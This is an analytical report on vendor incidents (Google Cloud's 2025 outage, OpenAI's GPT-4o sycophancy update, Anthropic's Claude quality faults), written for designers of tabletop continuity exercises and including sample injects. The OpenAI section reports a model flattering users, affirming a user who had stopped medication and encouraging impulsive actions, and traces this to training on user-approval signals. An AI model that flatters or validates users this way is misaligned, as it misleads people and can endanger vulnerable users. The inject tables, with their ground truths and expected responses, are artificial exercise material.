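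The most useful duration for an exercise is the time until the players' own service works again, which Google couldn't have measured.

### What customers saw before Google spoke

Ventrata sells booking software to tour operators and visitor attractions. Its public log, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), opens at 11:27, 19 minutes before Google's first notice. Ventrata wrote that it was looking into a reported problem with Google Cloud, that its own systems were still working, and that there might be "indirect impacts". By 11:45 it had found that web orders and payments were affected and that some transactions might not be going through. Four minutes later it reported that Google had acknowledged the outage. It reported that it had mostly recovered at 13:13 and fully recovered at 14:45.

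Ventrata published its first post at about the time Google finished installing its off-switch, so the company discovered its payment problem after the vendor had, in a sense, already fixed it. Players in an exercise can also face their hardest decisions about a fault when the vendor's engineers consider it nearly over.

Other customers posted notices earlier. Persona, which verifies identities online for other businesses, blamed Google at 11:08 in its *Widespread platform outage due to Google Cloud issues* (2025). At 12:30, Google said that us-central1 had mostly recovered and that everywhere else had fully recovered, but Persona reported at 12:56 and again at 13:12 that its US region "remains down".

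A status log records when a company decided to post, which may be well after its staff noticed something. GitLab, which hosts software code, published a more candid account in Kyrala (2025), *Incident Review*. Trouble began at 10:50, and the first alarms reached GitLab's engineers at 11:06. The web console they normally used to open support cases was down, so they turned to a shared chat channel and email. Google's status page was still green. GitLab's own measurements had gaps because it stored them with Google. Its staff handbook was also unreachable, and people struggled to remember whom to contact and even GitLab's customer number with Google.

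Google acknowledged that some customers had also lost their monitoring. GitLab's account adds the practical consequences and helps clarify what Google meant when it described its status page infrastructure as down. GitLab saw a page that loaded and showed no problem. Most likely customers could still read the page but Google couldn't update it, which is worse for customers than an error message would have been.

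ThousandEyes measures internet services from outside. Its *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025) found that identical requests could time out, return a server error or come back as "unauthorised", symptoms that suggest different causes. Tests of Spotify returned "unauthorised" throughout, and a help desk seeing that message would probably check the user's password first. ThousandEyes suggested that some copies of Service Control had treated the blank fields as a refusal. This is an inference, as Google described only crashes, but the error messages are still good material for injects.

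Public outage trackers were only partly helpful. According to CRN's *Cloudflare Blames Google Cloud For Mass Services Outages* (2025), users had filed about 14,000 reports on Google Cloud with the tracking site Downdetector by 11:25. But they also filed about 6,000 on Amazon's cloud and 1,000 on Microsoft's, though neither company's status page showed a fault. Someone who looked at 11:55 could reasonably have concluded that the problem affected the whole internet.

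Switching to another AI vendor didn't necessarily help either. IsDown's *Degraded Performance (Anthropic & Google)* (2025) has a notice from BlueFlame AI, whose product uses Anthropic and Google models, warning that both were producing more errors than usual because of the Google outage. VentureBeat also reported errors at Anthropic and login problems at OpenAI. A continuity plan that names a second model vendor needs to record which cloud that vendor runs on.

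### Cloudflare's report of the same day

Cloudflare, which speeds up websites and protects them from attack, published its own post-incident report on the day of the outage. *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* (Hartman and Desai, 2025) includes the failure rates that Google left out. The trouble started at 10:52 in Workers KV, a storage service that many other Cloudflare products use for settings and login data. About 90% of requests to Workers KV failed, as did every identity-based login through Cloudflare's access product and every request to Workers AI, its service for running AI models. An emergency override for disconnecting Cloudflare's secure-connection app also failed because it relied on Workers KV.

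Hartman and Desai never named Google. They wrote of a "third-party cloud provider" and accepted responsibility for having depended on it, although a Cloudflare spokesperson told CRN that this was a Google Cloud outage. Google's name could also be missing from notices further down the chain. Craft CMS, a web hosting business that relied on Cloudflare, passed on Cloudflare's explanation at 13:04 in *Craft Cloud is experiencing issues* (2025), and that explanation blamed an unnamed third party.

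Cloudflare's engineers also faced a decision that would suit an exercise. At 11:43, without knowing when Google would recover, they began looking for a way to move the access product to different storage. An hour later they were still working on a version of Workers KV that didn't depend on Google. Services began to recover at 13:23, before they had switched. Starting the work was sensible given what they knew at the time, and evaluators should judge players' decisions by what the players knew when they made them. Cloudflare later rebuilt Workers KV, as Robinson and Trautmann describe in *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance*.

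Hartman and Desai gave the outage as 2 hours 28 minutes in their otherwise careful report, but their timeline runs from 10:52 to 13:28, which is eight minutes longer.

### Three descriptions of the trigger

Google gave three different descriptions of what set off the crashes within about 27 hours. At 13:24 on the day of the outage, its account manager told GitLab that the cause was an incorrect change to "API endpoints", the addresses where programs send requests. At 23:34 Google published a short analysis that gave the cause as an "invalid automated quota update". Some customers repeated that wording on their own pages, as in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*. The full report, posted at 16:45 the next day, uses neither phrase. The passage that Willison (2025) copied from it on 14 June states that "a policy change was inserted" into the database, but not who or what inserted it.

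The versions are compatible if someone in a hurry used "endpoints" loosely. But in the full report, Google dropped the word "automated" without explanation and announced that it had frozen "manual policy pushes". The freeze might suggest that a person had made the change, or it might equally mean that Google had stopped everything it could while it made repairs. Hochstein even wondered whether a customer had submitted the change, and no public source establishes who or what did.

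The difference affects how a customer should judge the risk. If software generated the blank fields, it could do so again at any hour, whereas a mistake by one person might call for review by a second. Players who receive the first description might waste time checking their own connection settings. A designer can release the three wordings in order, at realistic intervals, as with CrowdStrike's two explanations.

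### Missing numbers and undated promises

Google disclosed a good deal about its code but very little about the effects. It reported "increased 503 errors" (503 means the service is unavailable), but not the share of requests that failed or the number of customers affected. It also didn't explain how the fields came to be blank. Hochstein listed other unanswered questions, including why this change had an off-switch but no flag, what the new checks were for, and whether any other policy change had gone out in the two weeks after 29 May. He accepted that companies generally can't share such answers, and hoped for a second report once Google had had more time.

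A designer can use Cloudflare's 90% as a rough guide to the high end of the failure rate, but that figure describes one service that depended heavily on Google's storage. ThousandEyes saw some regions respond normally while others failed. An exercise could cover both observations by assuming that 50 to 95% of requests fail and labelling that range as an assumption.

Google made seven promises but gave no dates for them. One is to make Service Control "fail open", so that requests go through when a check breaks. This would have prevented most of the outage, but it means serving some unchecked requests. Cloudflare deliberately designed its access product to refuse users it can't verify. Google also promised to send out policy data in stages. Hochstein asked whether staged updates would someday cause an outage because regions were working from different versions of the policies.

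The remaining promises concern feature flags, testing, backoff, faster communication with customers, and monitoring and status systems that keep working when Google Cloud is down. Customers can partly check whether Google has kept its promise on communication. When a power failure hit a London data centre in October 2026, Google Cloud's monitoring alerted its engineers within four minutes of the first effects on customers. The first public notice came 2 hours 35 minutes after those effects began, considerably later than in June 2025. The London outage had a different cause, so it is weak evidence about the status page's resilience. Google's report on it again promised quicker notices but gave no completion date for them, though it gave dates for most of the electrical repairs.

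Google's AI service had a worse case in February 2026. A configuration change to a safety filter disrupted its Gemini models for almost two hours, and the first entry in the public feed appeared more than 90 minutes after the models had recovered. Many customers received an error code that normally means they have sent too many requests, so they had some reason to think the fault was theirs.

### An inject: no status page and no monitoring

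The inject below returns to the clinic company, which now runs its booking system and its monitoring dashboard on the same vendor's cloud. It keeps Google's timing but changes which part fails. Players must discover that the dashboard is blank, so the inject begins with a telephone call, and the controllers have two screens ready to show when the manager starts to investigate.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
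| Event number | 3 |
| Designated scenario time | Thursday, 11:05 |
| Event type | Inject |
| Inject mode | Telephone, followed by two prepared screens if the manager looks for them |
| From | A receptionist at the north clinic, played by the simulation cell |
| To | Duty IT manager |
| Message | "EXERCISE ONLY. The booking system says I'm not authorised. I've logged in again twice and it's the same. The east clinic says theirs just hangs. Have you changed something?" |
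| Expected participant response | Rings other clinics before resetting any passwords; treats the blank dashboard as a lack of information and not as good news; looks for evidence from other customers of the same vendor; decides about paper booking without waiting for the vendor |
| Exercise objective | Within 20 minutes of the first call, the duty IT manager decides whether clinics move to paper booking and informs all twelve, in line with the continuity plan |
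| Notes | Ground truth: at 10:45 the cloud vendor sent every region a price list with an empty currency field, and the program that checks customers' requests crashes when it reads it. The vendor found the cause at 10:55, will finish its repair at 11:25 and will post its first notice at 11:46. Prepared screens: the dashboard reads "No data since 10:50"; the vendor's status page does not load. Labelled assumptions: 50 to 95% of booking requests fail; the booking system recovers between 12:30 and 14:30. The simulation cell picks a value from each range before play. If the manager searches for news, supply a ticketing company's post that blames the vendor, and an outage tracker that shows a spike for the vendor and a smaller one for its main competitor. If the manager asks for the vendor's emergency number, reply that the staff handbook won't open; the number is also on last month's invoice.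 If there is no decision by 11:25, release contingency inject 3a: the south clinic calls to say that it has given two patients the same appointment. For a harder version, let the status page load and show every service as green. |

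## OpenAI, April 2025: two reports on a model that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in its chatbot, ChatGPT, which then began agreeing with users too readily and praising almost anything they showed it. Because ChatGPT kept answering, the failure was harder to notice than those at CrowdStrike and Google, where customers could tell that something had stopped working.

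This behaviour is usually called sycophancy. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* defines it as a model siding too strongly with the user's point of view, even when that view is false, unethical or harmful.

OpenAI published a post-incident report, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April 2025 and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May. OpenAI disclosed only in the May report that some of its own testers had doubts before the launch.

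### An assistant that agreed with everyone

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT said it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) repeats an alarming case in which a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to hear radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking so clearly. In the May report, OpenAI accepted that the model had gone beyond flattery and had also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

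A sycophantic model is dangerous at work wherever staff use it to check something. If a claims handler writes "this one looks fine to pay", the model will probably agree. Fortune (2025) described two symptoms that a customer can test for without the vendor's help. The model may abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it, and it may answer the same question differently when the wording changes. An insurer could submit the same claim twice, once with a note that it looks genuine and once with a note that it looks suspicious, and compare the replies.

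OpenAI already had a rule against sycophancy in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave.

### Thursday to Tuesday

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Sam Altman, the chief executive, posted on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. OpenAI did little else to tell people. It later conceded that it hadn't proactively announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes contained too little information. A customer who noticed odd answers on Friday afternoon had almost no official information to compare them with.

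Users complained right away, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported. OpenAI spent two days monitoring early use and decided by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message, to reduce the flattery quickly without replacing the model. The rollback to an earlier version began on Monday and took about 24 hours, so it ended around the time the April report came out.

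Neither report gives a clock time. Based on the dates, a user could have had the new model for about three to five days, depending on when the update and the rollback reached them. An exercise designer can use that range as a labelled assumption.

### How OpenAI trained and approved the update

In the May report, OpenAI described how it makes such updates. Engineers start with a model already trained on a large body of text. They train it to imitate ideal answers written by people or other models, a step called supervised fine-tuning. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, and the training process scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Each source of scores is called a reward signal. One signal might measure whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users like it. The engineers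 choose how much each signal counts.

The balance matters because the signals can favor different answers. OpenAI hasn't published how it weighted them, so the numbers in this example are invented. When a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 90% of the total and user approval for the rest, the candid answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.54. If engineers then test three improvements separately, and each takes ten percentage points from the main signal, its weight is 80% in each test and the candid answer still leads by 0.70 to 0.58. All three together reduce the weight to 60%, and the flattering answer leads by 0.66 to 0.60.

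OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately before combining them, then runs several checks on the combined model. Those checks gave it a chance to catch a fault that appeared only in combination.

| Check | What it involves | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Prepared tests of maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, run before launch | Generally good |
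| "Vibe checks" | Experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it feels to use | Some felt that it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Tests of harm by malicious users and of answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No scores published |
| Small A/B test | A few real users get the new version, and OpenAI compares their ratings and usage with those of people on the old one | Users seemed to like it |

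For the most advanced models and risky new products, OpenAI adds red teaming, in which people try to make the model misbehave. It also had tests for some bad behaviours, such as deception, but mostly used them to track progress rather than to stop a launch. None of the checks before launch specifically measured sycophancy.

OpenAI's A/B test was a kind of staged rollout, but it failed differently from Google's. Google's faulty code never ran during its region-by-region release, whereas OpenAI's test users did encounter the faulty behaviour and rated it well.

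### A dial turned too far, or several changes at once

In the April report, OpenAI explained the cause in one sentence, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The May explanation is more detailed. The update combined changes to user feedback, memory (ChatGPT's use of earlier conversations) and how recent its data was, among others. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that each change had looked beneficial alone but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI said memory seemed to make sycophancy worse in some cases but not in general.

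These accounts are easier to reconcile than CrowdStrike's, since short-term feedback is one of the factors in the May version. But they differ on whether training on user ratings was new. In April, OpenAI wrote about thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as something it ordinarily used to teach its models. In May, it described a reward signal based on those ratings as an addition made in this update. The software developer Simon Willison was surprised that OpenAI appeared to be training on the ratings for the first time, after collecting them for years. A customer who had read only the April report would have thought that OpenAI had given too much weight to an existing signal, when it had added a new one.

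Neither report mentions one further possible cause. According to Georgetown Law, Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, posted that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. The May report mentions the system prompt only as part of the repair. If McLaughlin was right, Sunday night's patch removed part of the cause as well as treating the symptom.

Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, called the April report "relatively thin" and found it more notable that OpenAI had published anything. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) welcomed the May report as much more detailed and compared it to a good postmortem of an outage. The comparison seems right for the report's account of how OpenAI builds and approves a model, but the report lacks numbers that a good outage report would contain.

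### The launch decision

The most valuable passage in the May report explains why OpenAI launched the model even though some expert testers were uneasy about it. The evaluation scores were good, the A/B test had succeeded, and OpenAI decided to launch because the test users had responded well. It now calls this decision "the wrong call".

Customers can make little use of the technical cause, because nobody outside OpenAI can see its reward signals and the next bad update may have a different origin. But their own managers face the same decision OpenAI did whenever they adopt an AI tool or extend it to more staff. They will have a chart showing rising satisfaction and perhaps two experienced colleagues who don't like what they see. An exercise can put players in that position even if they know nothing about machine learning, and an evaluator can record what evidence the players asked for before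 they chose.

The passage is also unusual because OpenAI disclosed the evidence on each side, what it chose and why. CrowdStrike never identified who decided to release its file, and Google didn't explain how the blank fields entered its policy. OpenAI still left out who made the choice and how many testers had objected.

Testers' impressions are subjective, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed how often they had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out well, so players shouldn't conclude from this case that experts are always right. If the testers objected to every release, launching anyway was less reckless than it looks now. The better criticism is that OpenAI couldn't use the A/B test to check the testers' concern. People tend to like flattery, so users would have given good ratings to both a better model and a more flattering one. OpenAI had also trained the model partly on user approval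 and then judged the result by user approval. The testers' impressions were the only evidence in the process that both showed the change and didn't depend on user approval.

### What neither report contains

OpenAI published no measure of how sycophantic the model became, such as the share of poor plans it endorsed before and after the update. The May report only describes the model as "noticeably" more sycophantic and lists bad behaviours, so an exercise designer has to invent a figure.

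OpenAI's description of the A/B test is just as vague. "A small number" of ChatGPT's users could mean a few thousand people or several hundred thousand, and OpenAI didn't report how strongly they preferred the new version. It also didn't say how many users received the update. The April report gives ChatGPT's weekly audience as 500 million people, but that figure includes everyone who used the service, not just those who spoke to the faulty model.

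The text of Sunday's patch is missing too. Willison believed that OpenAI had deleted an instruction to match the user's "vibe", but noted that the company hadn't confirmed it. With the exact wording, customers who write their own system prompts could have checked them for a similar line.

Both reports acknowledge that sycophancy can cause distress, and the May report also mentions risks to mental health, but neither describes what happened to any individual. Georgetown Law asked how OpenAI had informed users that they'd received sycophantic answers. A company whose staff had used ChatGPT to review contracts that weekend would also have wanted advice on whether to review them again.

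The reports contain no such advice, and nothing for organisations that build their own products on the model. They discuss GPT-4o only as it runs in ChatGPT. A clinic or insurer with its own assistant would have had to ask OpenAI whether the update had reached that assistant, or run its own tests.

### What came out later

Hill and Valentino-DeVries fill several of these gaps in their November 2025 account, for which they interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. Engineers had made many candidate versions, and the one called HH did best with test users. Four employees said that people preferred its answers and were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. This return rate had become an important measure inside the company. In the May report, OpenAI had mentioned only "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests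 track.

The reporting also seems to conflict with the May report's account of the testers. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But a member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the reporters that HH had seemed off to the team because it was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a channel on Slack, the office messaging service, to discuss the problem as sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if these discussions took place outside the formal tests, but the warning still looks considerably more specific than the May report suggests.

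The two reports also differ on the order of events. In OpenAI's description, expert checks come before the A/B test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries place the Model Behavior team's check after it, when the good results were already in. Putting the check after the test is more useful in an exercise, because a doubt is harder to raise once everyone has seen good results.

Most seriously, the rollback didn't remove the sycophancy. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, known internally as GG, but Altman's complaint that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic had covered GG too. OpenAI didn't want to go further back because GG was better at maths, science and coding. The April report had told users that they now had a version with "more balanced behavior", which was presumably true compared with HH, but a customer could easily have concluded that the problem was over. Steven Adler,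 who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, had raised the question in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* soon after the rollback.

The Times also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. These figures cover a much longer period than the April update, and HH was in use for less than a week, so they can't be used as the update's toll.

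In February 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* summarised Wall Street Journal reporting on GPT-4o's retirement. OpenAI had trained updates to the model on millions of comparisons in which users picked the better of two answers. This suggests that users' preferences shaped GPT-4o through more than thumbs-up ratings, though the article doesn't link the comparisons to the April update specifically. OpenAI attributed the retirement to declining use. According to the Journal, OpenAI officials had also said in internal meetings that they found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm.

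Court filings have so far added more allegations than facts. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) concerns a young woman who killed herself in July 2025. It alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to be sycophantic to keep people talking, whereas OpenAI had called the effects of the April update unintended. The complaint quotes the April report as an admission about GPT-4o's design but omits the words that limited the statement to "this update". One of its examples of the model's changed tone dates from 21 April, three days before the rollout began, so it is not evidence about the update, although it fits later reporting that earlier versions were also sycophantic. Florida used the same sentence from the April report in its own lawsuit, according to PPC Land.

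Better evidence may come from the states. On 12 June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena that covers sycophancy and how the company keeps users engaged (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). If the subpoenaed records become public, they could include the A/B results and the testers' messages. Eight states sued in October, alleging that OpenAI had engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and then abused users' trust. OpenAI replied by pointing to its protections for young users and saying that no system can be perfect (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

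### Whether bad behaviour now blocks a launch

In the May report, OpenAI promised several changes but set no dates for them. It said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its approval process, give expert testers more weight, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and explain the known limitations of even small updates.

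The public evidence that OpenAI kept this promise is indirect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the company concluded it urgently needed sycophancy tests and would have to speed up its work on them. They also reported that GPT-5, the default model from August 2025, was less validating. But they don't mention OpenAI stopping any launch because of a model's behaviour. In July 2025, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and hadn't arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

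OpenAI still faces the commercial pressure behind its April decision. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI probably tests for sycophancy now, but it is much harder to judge from outside whether a poor result would stop an update that users loved.

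### An inject: the scores go up and two secretaries object

The inject below gives the clinic company a decision like OpenAI's. Four of its twelve clinics are trying out an AI assistant that reads draft referral letters and either approves them or lists what is missing. Staff rate each reply with a thumbs up or down. They prefer approvals because they can then send the letter and move on to the next.

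The players can quickly test the secretaries' complaint, if they think of it, by checking how the assistant responds to ten randomly chosen drafts. Before the vendor's update, it approved about 60% of drafts at the first attempt. At that rate, the chance that it would approve all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Ten approvals would therefore be good evidence that something has changed, and the players can read the ten letters to see whether the drafts have simply got better.

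| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event number | 6 |
| Designated scenario time | Tuesday, 09:30 |
| Event type | Inject |
| Inject mode | Email |
| From | The analyst who runs the trial, played by the simulation cell |
| To | Operations manager |
| Message | "EXERCISE ONLY. Great week for the letter assistant. Thumbs-up ratings have gone from 72% to 91% since Thursday, and a letter now takes six minutes instead of nine. Of the 33 people in the trial, 31 want to keep it. The other two are senior secretaries. One writes 'it approves everything now' and the other says it 'doesn't feel right'. The other eight clinics are keen to start. Can I switch them on at noon?" |
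| Expected participant response | Asks the two secretaries for examples; has someone read a sample of approved letters; asks the vendor whether the model has changed; decides whether the trial clinics may keep relying on the assistant's approval in the meantime |
| Exercise objective | Within 45 minutes of the analyst's email, the operations manager decides whether to extend the assistant and whether a person must check letters it has approved, and informs all twelve clinics, in line with the company's policy on new software |
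| Notes | Ground truth: the vendor updated the model on Thursday without announcing it, and the assistant now approves letters that lack lists of medicines or allergies. Labelled assumptions: it approves 90 to 100% of drafts; 20 to 40% of the letters approved since Thursday lack something the hospital needs. The simulation cell picks a value from each range before play. Prepared material: ten letters approved since Thursday, three of them with an obvious gap. If the manager contacts the vendor, wait 20 minutes and reply: "We have no open incidents. A minor update last week improved the assistant's tone." If the manager calls the secretaries, one has a single bad letter to show and the other has only an impression. If nobody has asked to see any letters by 10:00, release contingency inject 6a: a hospital returns a referral because the list of medicines is missing, and the assistant approved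 that letter on Friday. A manager who keeps the trial running can still meet the objective if a person checks the letters. Record what evidence the manager asked for and when. Do not use the word "sycophancy". |

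## Anthropic, August and September 2025: three overlapping faults behind one set of complaints

Anthropic makes Claude, a family of AI models named Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, from largest to smallest. In August and early September 2025, some of Claude's answers got worse. Users complained for weeks, unlike OpenAI's test users, who had liked their faulty model. But the complaints were inconsistent. Some people kept getting bad answers while others noticed nothing, and the symptoms ranged from a general loss of quality to stray Thai characters.

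Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), published on 17 September, traced the complaints to three separate faults that overlapped in late August. All three were in the software around the models, which sends each request to a server and turns a model's calculations into words.

### Wrong servers, stray characters and a missing word

The routing fault began on 5 August. Anthropic was preparing servers for a version of Sonnet 4 that could read up to a million tokens at once (a token is a word or part of one), and some short requests went to those servers by mistake. The resulting answers were worse, but Anthropic didn't explain why. A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, blamed a technique that lets a model handle longer texts but can make it less accurate on short ones. Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, presumed that the long-text servers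 ran a differently trained model.

On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, the way Anthropic spreads work across its servers, sent many more short requests to the long-text servers. Anthropic released a fix for the routing on 4 September.

The corruption fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. A feature meant to speed up the model then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and obvious syntax errors in code. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

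The compiler fault involved the way a model chooses words. A model writes one token at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. A program then discards the least likely tokens, to keep out nonsense, and picks one of the rest at random, weighted by probability. To find the likeliest tokens, the program has to compare results spread over dozens of chips, and Anthropic used a fast approximate method for this. The method was supposed to make mistakes only about very unlikely tokens, where they hardly matter.

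But the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, contained a latent defect. Under certain conditions, such as when particular numbers of requests were processed together, the approximate method returned completely wrong results and excluded the most likely token. A letter that should have continued "allergic to penicillin" might then have named a different drug.

Anthropic had met a similar problem in December 2024, when it found that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most likely token if randomness in token selection was turned off. It added a workaround, and later concluded that different parts of the calculation used numbers of different precision and so gave different results for which token was most likely. In late August 2025 it released code that corrected this mismatch and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had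 also been hiding the defect in the approximate method, so the repair exposed that defect.

The compiler fault was also hard to reproduce. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on a debugging tool could change the result. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and rolled that model back on 4 September. It rolled back Opus 3 on 12 September, after users' reports matched the symptoms. It also rolled back Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it never reproduced the fault there. It then switched to an exact method that was slightly less efficient. It warned that some customers who had adjusted the cut-off for unlikely tokens might want to adjust it again, so the repair could itself slightly change a customer's results.

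Many users suspected that Anthropic was saving money by serving a worse model. Anthropic replied that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, and no public evidence contradicts this. But the suspicion wasn't absurd, since both TPU faults involved code meant to make Claude run faster.

### Exposure depended on the route

Customers can use Claude through Anthropic's own products, which include the programming assistant Claude Code and an API (a connection for other companies' software). They can also buy access from Amazon, through a service called Bedrock, or from Google, through Vertex AI. Anthropic published these figures for the routing fault:

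| What Anthropic counted | Share misrouted | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to Sonnet 4 | About 0.8% | From 5 August |
| Requests to Sonnet 4 | 16% | Worst hour, on 31 August |
| Claude Code users who made a request | About 30%, at least once | While the fault lasted |
| Requests to Sonnet 4 on Bedrock | 0.18% at the peak | From 12 August |
| Requests on Vertex AI | Under 0.0004% | 27 August to 16 September |

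The 0.8% and 16% figures probably describe Anthropic's own platforms, since the partners' figures are much lower. On Vertex AI, fewer than one request in 250,000 was misrouted. An hourly peak isn't directly comparable with a three-week rate, but even the 0.8% from early August is at least 2,000 times the Vertex AI figure.

The corruption and compiler faults did not affect Bedrock or Vertex AI, even though the faults were on Google's chips and Vertex AI is a Google service. A customer therefore can't work out its exposure from the name of the model or the make of the chip. It needs a record of which route each department uses to reach the model, and few continuity plans are likely to contain one.

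The 30% figure is a share of people, whereas the others are shares of requests. A programmer may send hundreds of requests in a month, so a fault that affects a small share of requests can affect a large share of programmers at least once. Some readers were unsure from the original wording whether the 30% referred to all subscribers or only to active ones. An Anthropic employee explained on Hacker News that it meant users who had made a request during the period, and that the company had corrected the text.

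"At least once" could mean one bad answer or many, and Anthropic's routing made many more likely than the phrase suggests. The routing was "sticky", meaning that once a server had handled a request, follow-up messages usually went to the same server. Lockwood, who keeps public notes on Anthropic's systems, says this was for efficiency, because a server that has already processed a conversation can reuse some of that work.

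A made-up example shows how this concentrates the harm. Suppose 1,000 people each send ten messages and 0.8% of the messages, or 80, go to the wrong server. If each message were routed independently, about 77 people would be affected, nearly all of them only once. If each conversation stayed on the server where it began, eight people would be affected, and each would get all ten answers from the wrong server. The vendor would report 0.8% in both cases. The eight would be certain that the model was broken, while their colleagues, whose answers were fine, might well conclude that the eight were using it badly.

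### Why the faults lasted up to a month

Thirty days passed between the start of the routing fault and the release of its fix. Anthropic says it found early complaints hard to tell apart from the usual variation in feedback, and began investigating in late August, when complaints became more frequent and persistent. That difficulty is understandable, since complaints that a model has got worse are common and often turn out to be unfounded, as Willison (2025) pointed out in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*.

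Anthropic's own tests didn't pick up the decline, so they didn't help to separate the real complaints from the rest. Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety tests, has engineers make spot checks, and then uses a staged rollout. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final answer can miss the damage. Anthropic also conceded that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations, whose scores vary even when nothing is wrong. A test sent straight to a correctly configured server can't find a routing fault, which is presumably why Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

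Engineers couldn't freely read the bad conversations either, because Anthropic's privacy rules limit their access to what users write, particularly when a user hasn't reported the conversation as feedback. The rules protect customers, but a customer who presses the thumbs-down button and submits a report sends Anthropic the entire conversation, according to an employee's account on Hacker News. A clinic whose conversations contain patients' names would have to decide whether getting help is worth the disclosure.

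Three faults produced the complaints, each causing different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. A team that assumes a single cause will discard the reports that don't fit, and in this incident those reports were evidence of another fault.

The clearest missed opportunity came on 29 August, when negative reports jumped on the day of the load-balancing change. Anthropic knew about the reports but had no good way to link them to recent changes, and didn't immediately connect them to this one. Other explanations were available that day. Anthropic had just dealt with the corruption fault in Opus 4.1, and one customer's blog post mentions new usage limits for Claude Code on 28 August. Most people would have considered many other causes before a routine change to load balancing.

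### The notices of August and September

Anthropic's most informative notice was an early one, which IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025) preserves with a posting time of 17:02 UTC on 29 August. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.1 had been worse for some requests from 17:30 on 25 August to 02:00 on 28 August, dates that match the corruption fault. It listed symptoms customers could look for, including malformed responses and trouble with tool calling (the model's use of other software), and gave the cause as a rollout of the software that runs the models.

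The notice appeared 39 hours after the period it described had ended. IsDown recorded an incident of about nine hours because it measured how long the notice stayed open, but the degradation had lasted 56.5 hours. Anthropic marked the incident as resolved early on 30 August, which was correct for Opus 4.1. A manager who took this to mean that Sonnet 4 was also working normally would have been wrong, because the worst hour of the routing fault came the next day.

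Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of notices from 9 to 17 September, covers the other two faults. On 9 September Anthropic said the routing fault had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August to 4 September, with more impact from 29 August. It also described the compiler fault, without naming a cause, and marked both faults as resolved. On 12 September it added Opus 3 to the models affected by the compiler fault. Ten minutes later it said it had deployed mitigations for each cause and saw no ongoing issues.

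Eight days after the first of these notices, the postmortem showed that the "small percentage" had reached 16% during one hour. The phrase may still be true of the whole month, because the rate began at 0.8% and Anthropic hasn't published an average. But each request in that hour had roughly a one in six chance of going to the wrong place. The hour fell on a Sunday, when many offices were probably closed. Anthropic gave no figures for the following Monday to Thursday, when they would have been open.

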